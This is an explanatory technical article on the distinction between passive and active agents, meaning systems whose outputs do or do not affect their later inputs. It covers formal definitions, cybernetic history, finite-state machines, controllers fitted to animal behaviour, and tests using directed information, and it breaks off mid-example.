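# Passive and active agents: influence over one's own future inputs, and why analysis starts with the passive case

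## What makes a system passive or active

In the theory of agents, a system is active if its outputs affect its later inputs, and passive if they do not. The distinction is used in control engineering, the mathematics of learning and philosophical work on what an agent is, and it applies to thermostats and bacteria as well as to people and computer programs. Many definitions of agency and much of learning theory depend on it. Learning theory usually starts with passive systems because they cannot affect the inputs they receive.

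A system is active if its outputs influence its own future inputs, and passive if they don't. A weather forecaster who reads instruments each evening and announces the temperature expected tomorrow is passive, because the announcement doesn't affect the weather. A householder who reads the hall thermometer each evening and chooses a heating setting is active, because that setting affects tomorrow's reading. The two are otherwise similar, since both read a temperature and choose one in response, and either may draw on years of experience in doing so.

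### Observations, actions and policies

An *observation* is a symbol that a system receives from its environment at one step. An *action* is a symbol that the system emits at one step, whether or not it has any effect, so the forecaster's announcement and the turn of a dial are both actions. The *environment* is whatever takes in the system's actions and returns observations. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter models the system and its environment as two machines that share two tapes. In each cycle, the system writes an action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes an observation on the other, and the system reads that observation. Each machine also has a private working tape. Hutter points out that this model is symmetrical. He then breaks the symmetry by adding a credit, which is a number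 that arrives with each observation and whose total the system tries to maximize.

The *history* is the sequence of actions and observations exchanged so far, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action, after any history. The textbook section *Agents and Environments* gives the example of a program that buys toilet paper for a household. Its observations are today's price and the number of rolls in stock, and its action is the number of rolls to order. One possible policy is to order four dozen rolls if the stock is below five dozen and the price is under 90% of its average over the last 20 days, otherwise one dozen if the stock is below a dozen, and otherwise nothing. The program needs some memory to follow this policy because it observes only the current price, but a running record of 20 prices is enough.

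Let $a_t$ be the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation that follows. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid a_1 o_1 \dots a_{t-1} o_{t-1})$, and an environment $\mu$ gives the probability $\mu(o_t \mid a_1 o_1 \dots a_{t-1} o_{t-1} a_t)$. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) uses the same set-up, apart from notation. Both the policy and the environment may depend on the complete history, and the environment need not have a simple state that the system could observe. The main restriction is that an observation can depend on earlier actions but never on later ones.

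### The definition

Hold fixed the observations received so far, $o_{<t} = o_1 \dots o_{t-1}$. Now compare two sequences of actions, $a_{1:t}$ and $a'_{1:t}$, that somebody outside the system might impose on it. The agent is *passive* in the environment $\mu$ if

$$\mu(o_t \mid o_{<t}, a_{1:t}) = \mu(o_t \mid o_{<t}, a'_{1:t})$$

for every step $t$, every possible next observation, every run of past observations that can occur, and every such pair of action sequences. It is *active* if the equality fails anywhere. The effect may be tiny, or arrive a hundred steps late, or follow only one peculiar history, and the system still counts as active. So the definition is exact but rather blunt, and anyone who wants to know how much influence a system has will need a measure of degree as well.

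For a passive agent, the actions drop out of the formula, leaving $\mu(o_t \mid o_{<t})$. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the probability of the whole stream of observations, which therefore does not depend on the agent's actions either. One could therefore record the stream in advance and play it back. For example, a year of weather records can test any number of forecasters, but a year of hall temperatures from one house cannot test a different way of running the heating, because the readings depend on how the first householder ran it.

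We speak of actions imposed from outside because a record of which observations tend to follow which actions can be incomplete or misleading. If a householder always turns the heating up when the hall falls below 17 degrees, no record of that house, however long, shows what happens at 16 degrees with the heating off, so the record gives no probability for that case. A record can also show an association when the action has no effect. Suppose a forecaster steps outside and smells rain but doesn't enter the smell in the log. The forecaster will announce rain more often on the eve of wet days, so the log will show announcements and weather moving together more than the logged instruments can explain, although the announcements don't affect the weather. If the forecaster instead chose "rain" or "dry" by tossing a coin, the association would disappear. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes demonstration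 software for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), therefore warns that the vertical bar in $\mu$ is an abuse of notation. Actions are inputs to the environment, like the arguments of a function, and $\mu$ does not come from conditioning on them in a joint distribution.

The definition of "passive" doesn't limit what goes on inside the system or how much it outputs, so the everyday sense of the word is misleading here. The forecaster is still passive even after keeping fifty years of records, revising the method after every mistake and announcing something different each evening.

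Passivity depends on both the forecaster and $\mu$, since the definition includes both. A thermostat becomes passive if someone cuts the wire to its boiler. It still follows the same rule, but its switching no longer affects the room. The toilet-paper program is active because an order today raises the stock tomorrow. One household's order presumably doesn't change the price, so a version of the program that received only the price would be passive. That version would be active if it bought for a chain of shops large enough to move the market.

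A machine's environment can affect what it is able to do. The LessWrong post *realizability for finite state reactive agents* concerns machines with a fixed, finite number of internal states. A reader asked what happens if such a machine interacts with something that works like a tape. The post's author replied that if the environment records the machine's actions and later returns them as observations, the two together can do things that the machine cannot do alone. If observations do not depend on past actions, the machine's only memory is its internal states.

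### How the distinction arose

The terms "passive" and "active" are older than this definition and were first used for a different distinction. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow set out to classify the behaviour of animals and machines using only their inputs and outputs. The short essay became one of the founding texts of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. According to Andrew Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast from tracking data where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

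"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behaviour as active or passive by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, perhaps from a store that it filled earlier. It is passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown stone. The soaring of a bird is also passive by this test, because the bird steers using the energy of the wind. In this report, however, a system is active if it influences its own later inputs. The soaring bird is active in this sense because tilting its wings changes what it will see and feel a moment later. A battery-powered weather station that broadcasts forecasts is active by the energy test, because it supplies its own output energy, but passive in this report's sense, because its broadcasts don't affect its next readings.

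In the 1943 scheme, Rosenblueth and colleagues divide active behaviour into purposeful and random, and only then divide purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. They use "feedback" narrowly, for signals from the goal that correct the behaviour while it is under way, as in a target-seeking torpedo. They mention a broader sense, which covers an electrical amplifier that returns part of its output to its input, but set it aside. A frog striking at a fly uses no feedback in the narrow sense, because the strike ends before nerve signals could adjust it. The frog is still active by the definition above, because the strike changes what the frog senses afterwards.

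*A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, a later account of these years, describes the problem as already one of signals in closed paths, with energy "immaterial", before Rosenblueth and Wiener began to work together. That may fairly describe where the field was heading, but it fits poorly with an essay whose first division is by energy.

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) explicitly includes an agent's influence on its own later inputs in its definition of an autonomous agent. Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would not make every computer program an agent. A well-known textbook had defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. They objected that every program meets this definition if the environment is just whatever provides the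 input and takes the output. They defined an autonomous agent as a part of an environment that senses and acts on its surroundings over time. Its actions must serve an agenda of its own and influence what it will sense later. They acknowledge that a thermostat is an agent by this definition, but a payroll program is not, because its output does not normally change its later input.

The payroll program is not a clean test of that last requirement, though. Franklin and Graesser note that it also runs once and then stops until it is called again, so it fails the requirement to act over time as well. A forecaster that senses and issues announcements continuously, but has no effect on its later observations, would isolate the point better. Franklin and Graesser also say that systems are agents or not only "with respect to some environment". For example, a robot with only visual sensors is not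 an agent in a place without light. In the terms used here, the robot is passive there because it gets the same blank observation whatever it does.

Their definition requires more than the formal one. A heater that runs on a timer and ignores the readings of its own thermometer is active under the formal definition, because it changes its later observations. But it does not form a *closed loop*, in which actions affect later observations and those observations affect later actions. Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs influence in one direction, in both, or something more. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) speculates that both directions are necessary and together sufficient.

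In his 2000 paper, Hutter applied the distinction to problems rather than systems. A problem is passive if the system's output does not influence the environment, as in predicting the next symbol of a sequence or classifying objects. Active problems include playing games such as chess and function minimisation, the search for the lowest value of an unknown function with as few trials as possible. He held that the passive problems all reduce to induction, the prediction of a sequence from its past, and that the active ones do not.

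A system is passive if it does not influence its own observations, so "does not influence the environment" is a slightly loose description of passivity, even for Hutter's own examples. A system can influence its observations merely by choosing where to look. In function minimisation, the trials don't change the function, but they determine which of its values the system sees. The payroll program has a considerable effect on the world, since it moves money into people's accounts, but it is passive because none of that effect normally comes back as input.

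*Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, a later paper by Hutter, describes the difference in terms of probabilities. In prediction, which "means guessing the future, but not influencing it", the probability of the next symbol depends only on past symbols. For a full agent, it also depends on past actions. Between the two, Hutter places a system that acts and suffers a loss depending on both its action and the outcome, while the outcome is independent of the action. This system is still passive by the formal definition. For example, when someone decides whether to carry an umbrella, the decision affects whether they get wet but not whether it rains.

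If the loss is part of the observation, as the credit is in Hutter's 2000 model, a forecaster who is marked "right" or "wrong" each day receives an input that depends on the announcement, and the equality fails. If the forecaster also sees the weather, the mark adds no information, because the forecaster could work it out from the weather, the announcement and a known scoring rule. It is then sensible to leave the mark out of the observation and still call the forecaster passive. But suppose the forecaster receives only the mark, and rain, snow and sunshine are all possible. A forecaster who says "rain" and is told "wrong" does not learn whether it snowed or was sunny, while one who said "snow" would have learned whether it snowed. The forecaster is then active, because the announcement determines what the forecaster can learn, much as a trial does in function minimisation.

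### Other uses of the words

In reinforcement learning, a "passive" learner follows a fixed policy and tries to estimate how good that policy is, while an "active" learner also chooses what to do. A robot that follows a prescribed route through a maze and estimates the value of each junction is passive by that definition, but active by the one used here, because it would see a different corridor if it turned differently.

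Research on automata learning uses the two words differently again. "Passive" learning means inferring a machine from a given set of recorded inputs and outputs, and "active" learning means querying the machine, for instance by choosing its inputs and observing its outputs. Both words describe the investigator's access to data. An investigator who works only from the logs of a thermostat wired to its boiler is therefore doing passive learning, even though the thermostat influences its own future inputs.

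The LessWrong post on finite-state agents draws another contrast, between "passive evaluators", which read a string and accept or reject it, and "active, online systems", which emit an action for every observation. A system that is active in this sense is still passive by the formal definition when its observations come from a fixed recording.

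## Drawing the boundary and writing the system as a finite-state machine

Whether a system affects its later observations depends partly on what one counts as the system, so moving the boundary can turn a passive system into an active one. To classify a system, one therefore has to decide what is inside it, list the observations it can receive and the actions it can emit, and then write two rules, one for how its internal state changes and one for what it emits.

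### A man and his notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) asked where the mind ends and the world begins. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and routinely writes useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is normal, simply recalls it. Clark and Chalmers hold that "the notebook plays for Otto the same role that memory plays for Inga", and that Otto therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked (passage reprinted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*). The philosopher Brie Gertler considers this claim about belief more contentious than their claim that a calculator someone always carries may be part of that person's cognitive processing.

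We can describe Otto as a machine without settling what he believes, but the description depends on whether the notebook is inside the boundary. Suppose the radio announces each morning whether the museum is open, and a neighbour sometimes asks Otto about it later in the day. Nothing Otto does affects the radio or the neighbour. He forgets the announcement within minutes, but he always writes it down in the notebook.

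With the notebook inside the boundary, the observations are "open", "closed" and "asked", and the actions are "yes", "no" and silence. The system has two internal states, one for each word that can be on the page. An announcement sets the state, while a question leaves it unchanged and gets the matching answer. This system is passive because its answers don't affect its later observations.

If the notebook is outside the boundary, writing is an action, and the word on the page is part of each observation. Otto now needs only one internal state, since he can always copy down what he hears and read out what he sees. But he is active, because what he writes in the morning determines what he sees in the afternoon. The same man and notebook can therefore be described either as a passive system with memory or as an active system without memory in a more complicated environment.

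The same trade is possible for any system with finitely many internal states. If the system outputs its next state along with its action, and the environment returns that state with the next observation, the system needs only one internal state, but its lists of actions and observations are longer.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, used this trade to make learning easier. In one test problem, a cart drives back and forth along a track, picking up a load at one end and dropping it at the other. The cart can't observe whether it is loaded, so halfway along the track it can't tell which way to go. One bit outside the learner solves the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading end and drives right while the bit is set, then clears it at the loading end and drives left while it is clear. Peshkin and colleagues describe two ways to supply $L$ such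 bits. The designer can add $L$ actions that change the bits, each of which takes a step. Alternatively, every ordinary action can also choose the value of every bit, which takes no extra steps but multiplies the number of actions by $2^L$.

*The act of remembering* (2020) calls the original environment combined with the external memory a "memory-augmented environment". If the memory module is expressive enough, the best policy that uses only the latest observation of this larger environment does as well as the best policy of any kind in the original one.

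An environment can also hold a record that nobody meant to store. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some different observation occurred earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page. Whenever she sees the folded page, she must have seen that page unfolded before. They prove that a history $H$ which contains an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing any information about the next one. If $H'$ is the shortened history, then

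$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H'),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells about another. The definition doesn't require the agent to have made the artifact. If puddles form only after rain, a forecaster who sees a puddle doesn't need to remember the rain, so a passive system can save memory in this way too.

Martin and colleagues then tested learning programs that had to find a goal on a 13 by 13 grid. In one version the programs could see a shortest path to the goal, and in the other they saw only faint noise that marked each cell. A program with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more in total with the path visible than a program with 64 weights per action earned without it. This is good evidence that markings in the environment can replace capacity inside the learner. It is weaker evidence that the learner stored its own past there, because the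 experimenters drew the path and it led to a goal the program had not yet found. In a later experiment by the same group, the path forms as the agent moves, which is closer to Otto's case.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, give a condition that the boundary between an agent and its environment has to meet. They treat an agent as a region of a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn black or white according to the eight cells around them. The agent's internal state, inputs and outputs are all groups of cells, and nothing on the grid marks where the agent stops. They prove that the region behaves as an agent facing an environment if the outside cells that determine its next internal state are exactly its input cells. Everything outside the boundary that can alter the state must therefore count as an observation. If the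 neighbour sometimes writes in Otto's notebook, and the notebook is inside the boundary, then those entries are observations too. If they were left out, some changes in the state would have no cause in the description.

The boundary can also lie inside the agent. The textbook section *2.1 Agents and Environments* divides an agent into a body and a controller that receives its percepts from the body. If the boundary encloses only the controller, a robot's arm is part of the environment, and the robot's actions are signals to its motors rather than movements.

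### Mealy machines

Once the boundary and the two lists are fixed, the rules can take the form of a *Mealy machine*, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and its latest input. It consists of a finite set of states $Q$ with a start state $q_0$, a finite set of observations $O$, a finite set of actions $A$, and two functions:

$$\delta: Q \times O \to Q, \qquad \lambda: Q \times O \to A.$$

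When the machine reads observation $o$ in state $q$, it emits $\lambda(q,o)$ and moves to $\delta(q,o)$. It reads before it emits, so its output for $o_t$ is the action $a_{t+1}$ in the earlier notation. Otto with his notebook is a Mealy machine with two states. In a Moore machine, the output depends on the state alone. Splitting each state into copies, one for each output the machine can emit on entering it, turns any Mealy machine into a Moore machine.

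The post *realizability for finite state reactive agents*, which came out of the Dovetail Research Fellowship in 2026, defines a *Finite-State Reactive Agent* as a Mealy machine that emits exactly one action for each observation. Vardhan, a Dovetail fellow, posed the underlying question: which agents can a finite automaton faithfully describe, and which observable signs show that such a description is impossible or misleading?

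The post's main theorem answers this for deterministic behaviour. Let $f$ be a rule that assigns a string of actions $f(u)$ to every finite string of observations $u$. Some Finite-State Reactive Agent follows $f$ if and only if three conditions hold:

1. $f(u)$ is always as long as $u$, so there is one action per observation.
2. If more observations $w$ arrive after $u$, then $f(uw)$ begins with $f(u)$, so the rule never revises an action already emitted.
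3. The possible histories fall into finitely many classes, where two histories belong to the same class if every continuation draws the same further actions after both.

The second condition excludes, for example, a rule that gives one action per observation but makes the first action depend on whether the whole string has an even or odd number of symbols. Each new observation would require a different first action, but the system would already have taken the first one.

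For the third condition, let $f_u(w)$ be the actions that the rule emits during $w$ after the history $u$, so that $f(uw)$ is $f(u)$ followed by $f_u(w)$. Then $u$ and $v$ are in the same class if $f_u(w) = f_v(w)$ for every $w$. The comparison covers only actions still to come, because if it covered the complete strings $f(uw)$ and $f(vw)$, histories of different lengths could never share a class, and every rule would have infinitely many classes.

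One direction of the proof starts with a machine. It emits one action at a time and can't take any back, so the first two conditions hold. If two histories leave it in the same state, it will respond identically to all later inputs, so the histories belong to the same class, and there can't be more classes than states.

For the other direction, we use the classes as the states. Let $[u]$ be the class of $u$, and let the machine start in the class of the empty history. On reading $o$ in state $[u]$, the machine moves to $[uo]$ and emits the last symbol of $f(uo)$. Neither the new state nor the action depends on which member of the class we pick. If $u$ and $v$ are in the same class, then $f_u(ow) = f_v(ow)$ for every $w$, so the next action is the same after both, and $uo$ and $vo$ are again in the same class. By induction on the length of $u$, the machine emits exactly $f(u)$ on input $u$.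 This machine is also the smallest possible, since one with fewer states would be in the same state after two histories from different classes, even though some continuation requires different actions after each.

### One rule that needs three states and one that needs infinitely many

The post works through a machine that reads a string of 0s and 1s and emits 1 until two 1s come in a row, then emits 0 forever. It has three states, and each entry below gives the output and then the next state.

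| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: no 11 so far, and the last symbol was not 1 | 1, A | 1, B |
| B: no 11 so far, and the last symbol was 1 | 1, A | 0, C |
| C: 11 has occurred | 0, C | 0, C |

Starting in A, the input 10110 takes the machine through B, A, B, C and C, and the output is 11100. No machine with fewer states can do this job, because any two of these states require different outputs for some next symbol. If the next symbol is 1, the output must be 1 after a history in A and 0 after a history in B. If it is 0, the output must be 1 after a history in A or B and 0 after a history in C.

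The count of three covers all possible inputs, including those a particular environment never sends. If the source never produced two 1s in a row, the machine would never enter C, and an observer couldn't distinguish it from a one-state machine that always emits 1. So the theorem gives the number of states a rule needs in general, and a system in a particular environment may need fewer.

A rule that outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s received so far is a perfect square (0, 1, 4, 9 and so on), and 0 otherwise, meets the first two conditions but not the third. Suppose one history contains $i$ ones and another contains $j$ ones, with $i < j$. If $N$ is large enough that $N^2 > i$ and $2N+1 > j-i$, then after $N^2 - i$ more ones arrive, the first history contains $N^2$ ones, a perfect square. The second contains $N^2 + (j-i)$, which lies strictly between $N^2$ and $(N+1)^2$ and so is not a square.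 The outputs differ, so the two histories belong to different classes. This holds for every pair $i < j$, so there are infinitely many classes.

A finite-state machine can track some properties of a number that grows without limit. Another of the post's examples reads a binary number digit by digit and emits its remainder after division by $k$. This takes only $k$ states, because the new remainder depends only on the old remainder and the new digit. A finite-state machine can't implement the square rule because the gaps between squares keep growing, so the exact total always matters eventually. But the theorem is about machines that run forever. A 64-bit counter has finitely many states, and at a billion ones per second it would take more than five hundred years to overflow.

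The post calls its machines active only because they emit actions, and the theorem holds whatever produced the string of observations. The three-state machine would have the same table of rules whether it read its symbols from a file or its output switched the source of the next symbol on or off.

### What learning means in a fixed machine

A machine whose functions $\delta$ and $\lambda$ never change can still respond differently to the same input after different experiences. Much of what people call learning fits that description, although the post uses the word to mean updating a policy from data, which it sets aside. Here is a two-state model of a dog, where 1 means that it salivates and 0 means that it doesn't.

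| State | Bell | Food | Bell with food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0, untrained | 1, untrained | 1, trained |
| Trained | 1, untrained | 1, trained | 1, trained |

If the inputs are bell, bell with food, bell, bell, the outputs are 0, 1, 1, 0. The first bell has no effect. After one pairing with food, the bell alone produces saliva, but that one bell without food undoes the training.

Real dogs learn more slowly. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *4.1 Classical Conditioning*, Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated to the bell alone after several pairings. A machine that needed five pairings would have to count them, so it would need at least six states. A computer program that learns by adjusting stored numbers is also a finite-state machine if its memory is limited. The stored numbers are part of its state, and the rule for adjusting them is part of $\delta$. Its policy, in the sense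 of a rule covering every possible history, stays the same while the numbers change.

The model dog is passive as long as the experimenter decides when the food comes. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between Pavlovian conditioning, in which food or another significant event arrives regardless of what the animal does, and instrumental conditioning, in which the animal selects actions by their consequences.

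The loop closes if the dog presses a lever whenever it salivates and each press delivers food with the next bell. The bell rings at every step. The dog does not salivate at the first bell. The experimenter adds food once, with the second bell. The dog salivates, becomes trained and presses the lever, so food comes with the third bell and every bell after it. The outputs are 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The dog's table is the same as before, and only the source of the food has changed.

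The dog is now active, but it still doesn't select its actions by their consequences. Suppose someone rewires the lever so that food comes with every bell except the one after a press. A dog that never pressed would eat at every bell. This dog gets food at the first bell, salivates and presses. The second bell comes without food, but the dog is trained, so it salivates and presses again, and becomes untrained. The third bell also comes without food, and the dog does nothing, so food comes with the fourth. This cycle repeats indefinitely, with the dog pressing at two out of three bells and eating at one out of three.

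A machine with two states can show a simple form of instrumental learning if its state records which of two levers to press next. It presses the left lever in one state and the right lever in the other. If food follows, the machine stays in the same state and presses that lever again; otherwise it switches states and tries the other lever.

### Finite and passive are separate simplifications

Neither finiteness nor passivity implies the other. The dog with the lever is finite but active. The perfect-square rule, applied to a recorded string of bits, is passive but not finite.

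A finite-state machine in a closed loop with a finite, deterministic environment must eventually settle into a repeating cycle. The environment's state determines the machine's next observation, and the machine's action helps determine the environment's next state. If the machine has $m$ states and the environment has $n$, together they are always in one of $mn$ joint states, and the current joint state determines the next. Over $mn$ steps they pass through $mn+1$ joint states, counting the start, so at least one must occur twice. Everything between the two occurrences then repeats forever.

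With the rewired lever, for example, the dog has two states, and so does its environment, which needs to record only whether the dog has just pressed. That makes four joint states, so they must repeat within four steps, and in fact they repeat every three. For larger systems the limit is too high to be useful in practice. A machine with 10 bits of memory and an environment with 20 bits have $2^{30}$ joint states, so they could run for about a billion steps before repeating.

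The limit depends on the environment being finite and deterministic. If the environment is random, the same joint state can lead to different successors, and the sequence need not repeat. If a recording never repeats, even a passive one-state machine that copies its input will produce output that never repeats.

An environment that can store an unlimited amount of the machine's writing removes the restriction. Alan Turing's model of a general computer consists of a finite control and an endless tape. At each step, the control reads the symbol under its head, writes a symbol and may move the head by one cell. If we draw the boundary around the control, the control is a Mealy machine. The tape is its environment, the symbol under the head is its observation, and writing and moving are its actions. This is the tape-like environment discussed under the post.

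With a tape, the perfect-square rule becomes easy. Suppose the count has just reached $k^2$, with the head on the home cell and the first blank cell $k$ places to the right. At each new 1, the machine moves the head one cell right until it reaches the blank. At the next 1, it marks the blank and leaves the head where it is. It then moves the head one cell left at each 1 until the head is home. The trip takes $k + 1 + k = 2k+1$ ones, and $k^2 + 2k + 1 = (k+1)^2$, so the head is at home exactly when the count is a perfect square. The first blank is now $k+1$ places away, as the next trip requires. The control needs only four states if it uses special marks for the home cell and the cell next to it.

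Like Otto's notebook, the counter's tape can be placed inside or outside the boundary. With the tape outside, the system has four states and is active, because its movements and marks change what it reads next. With the tape inside, the system has infinitely many states and is passive, because it has no effect on the incoming 0s and 1s. One can also put everything inside, as Lewandowski and colleagues do when they describe a complete Turing machine as a single process whose state includes the control, the head position and the tape contents. A physical machine's tape is finite, so the $mn$ limit still holds, with an enormous $n$.

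### Fitting finite-state controllers to animals

So far, the rules have been known in advance. But an investigator watching an animal has only a record of what it observed and did. Nicoletti and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, developed a way to infer a small machine from such records.

Animals often act differently after the same history, so Nicoletti and Celani used finite-state controllers, whose rules give probabilities. In state $m$, the controller takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid m)$. It then receives observation $y$ and moves to state $m'$ with probability $g(m' \mid m, a, y)$. The first state has probability $\rho(m_0)$. The probability of a series of actions, given the observations, is

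$$P(a_{0:T} \mid y_{0:T}) = \sum_{m_0,\dots,m_{T+1}} \rho(m_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid m_t)\, g(m_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t, y_t).$$

The sum runs over all paths the unseen states could have taken. Nicoletti and Celani searched for the $\rho$, $\pi$ and $g$ that made the recorded actions most probable. The formula doesn't model how the environment produces observations, so the method works whether or not the actions influence them.

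They first tried it on artificial agents whose rules they knew. One agent adds up the digits it receives and chooses action A if the total is even and B if the total is odd. The environment returns a digit from 0 to 4 after A and from 6 to 9 after B, so the agent is active. From 50 runs of 100 steps each, the method found a three-state controller that matched the agent exactly. One state covers the random first action, and the other two record whether the total is even or odd. The total can grow without limit, but as with the remainder machine, most of that information does not affect later actions.

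The next test used recordings of rats. A rat kept its nose in a central port for 1.5 seconds while clicks played on its left and right, then chose a side, and got water if it chose the side with more clicks. Nicoletti and Celani used about 4,500 trials from three rats, half to fit the controllers and half to check them. They divided time into steps of 1/40 of a second. Each step had four possible observations (left click, right click, silence and the end signal) and three possible actions (listen, go left and go right).

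Controllers with two or three states did no better than chance at the final choice. A four-state controller reproduced the rats' choices well, and a five-state one did slightly better. In the four-state version, two states carry out the final choice, leaving two to store what the rat has heard. One stands for "left" and the other for "right", and each click on the opposite side switches the controller to the other state with a probability of about 0.21. On average, the controller keeps a running comparison of left and right clicks in which recent clicks count for more. The five-state version adds an undecided state between "left" and "right", which makes the controller slower to discard earlier evidence when the clicks change sides.

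The mice instead chose repeatedly between two ports, one of which gave water with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. After each choice there was a 2% chance that the ports would swap. Of the 159 series of choices, 126 were used for fitting and 33 for checking. Here too, four states were enough to match how often the mice chose the better port and how quickly they switched after a swap. The states form a line from "firmly left" to "firmly right". Water moves the controller towards an end of the line, and its absence moves the controller towards the middle, where it is more likely to try the other port. The controller resembles the two-lever machine described above but switches less readily. Several standard models, in which past actions don't affect the hidden state, failed to reproduce how long the mice stuck with a port.

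The mice are active because the port they choose affects whether they get water. The rats are passive because the clicks don't depend on what they do, but this is partly because Nicoletti and Celani didn't count the water a rat gets for a correct choice as an observation. If they had, the rats would be active too.

The controller's small number of states doesn't show that a rat's brain has four or five states. Nicoletti and Celani pooled the three rats, so the controller describes an average animal. They also imposed the division into listening states and choosing states in advance, though they report that a staged fitting procedure recovers it from the data. For one of their artificial agents, several different controllers produced exactly the same behaviour, so nobody could tell them apart from behaviour alone. The amount of data also limits how many states anyone could detect. A controller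 with $M$ states, $A$ actions and $Y$ observations has $M(1 + A + MAY)$ parameters, which for the mice means 76 with four states and 280 with eight.

The difference between the rats and the mice matters most when we use a fitted controller to predict behaviour in a new situation. For the rats, we only need to make up a sequence of clicks and run the controller on it. But each of the mice's rewards depends on which port the controller chooses, so we can't write out the rewards beforehand, and we need a model of the ports as well as the controller.

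## Testing whether a system's outputs change its later inputs

A finite-state machine's table doesn't show whether its actions affect its later observations. To find out, an investigator has to vary the actions and see whether the later observations change.

### Setting the action by hand

The definition of a passive agent compares sequences of actions that somebody outside the system imposes on it, and the test does the same. For a thermostat in a hall, it could go like this:

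1. Disconnect the thermostat from the boiler and wire the boiler to a separate switch. The thermostat still reads the temperature and clicks on and off, but its output no longer reaches the hall.
2. Wait for a particular history, such as an hour in which the hall cooled from 18 to 17 degrees with the heating off.
3. Toss a coin. For heads, turn the heating on for half an hour. For tails, leave it off.
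4. Record the temperature over the next few hours.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and compare the temperatures that followed heads with those that followed tails.

If the two distributions differ, the thermostat is active whenever it is connected to the boiler. Choosing the action by coin flip keeps it independent of the weather and of anything else that affects the hall. The two arms must also differ only in the action. If the experimenter has to open the front door to turn the heating on, but not to leave it off, the test also measures the effect of the draught.

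We hold the history fixed because an effect can cancel out when we average over different histories. Suppose pressing a button turns a lamp off if it was on and on if it was off. If the lamp starts on half the time, it ends up on half the time whether or not we press the button, so the button seems to do nothing. But if we look only at cases where the lamp was on beforehand, pressing the button always turns it off.

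The experimenter may also need to impose several actions in a row. For example, a door with a two-digit code won't open if the experimenter sets one digit correctly and the system always gets the other wrong.

The test is better at showing that a system is active than at showing that it is passive. If an action raises the chance of some observation from 10% to 90%, a couple of dozen trials will reveal the effect. If it raises the chance from 50% to 51%, the experimenter needs about 40,000 trials of each action for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The effect may also appear only after a history that nobody tried. The belief that a forecaster has no influence on the weather therefore rests mostly on what we know about weather, not on such trials.

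### Mutual information and directed information

Information theory offers a way to say how much influence there is. The *entropy* of a variable $X$, written $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.469 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

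$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Mutual information is symmetric. Its value for a forecast and the weather is the same in either direction, so it can't show which of the two affects the other.

Directed information takes account of the order of events. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Hans Marko's work on two-way communication in the 1960s and credits James Massey with giving it its present form in 1990. Marko applied his measures to a pair of monkeys. In a pattern he called "dictator", one monkey's actions were harder to predict than the other's and also gave more information about what the other would do next.

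For an agent whose action $a_t$ comes just before the observation $o_t$, the directed information from actions to observations over $n$ steps is

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t};\, O_t \mid O_{1:t-1}).$$

Each term is the amount that the actions so far tell about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations already tell. In the other direction, the sum includes only observations that came before the action:

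$$I(O_{1:n-1} \to A_{1:n}) = \sum_{t=2}^{n} I(O_{1:t-1};\, A_t \mid A_{1:t-1}).$$

*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, uses the same indexing. The delay matters because, if the second sum also included $O_t$, a system that acts at random and then sees a copy of each action would appear to respond to the copies.

### Three binary cases

In the following cases, every action and every observation is a 0 or a 1.

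A source emits one bit per step, and each bit matches the previous one with probability 0.9. A forecaster always predicts that the next bit will be the same as the last, so $a_t = o_{t-1}$. Over a long run, 0s and 1s are equally common and the forecast is right 90% of the time, so the mutual information between a forecast and the next bit is $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. But the directed information from forecasts to bits is zero, because the earlier bits completely determine each forecast.

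**(b) Random actions in a copying environment.** The system tosses a fair coin at each step and emits the result. The environment returns the same bit with probability 0.9 and the opposite bit otherwise. The mutual information between an action and the next observation is again 0.531 bits. This time the directed information from actions to observations is also 0.531 bits per step, because each coin toss is independent of the earlier observations.

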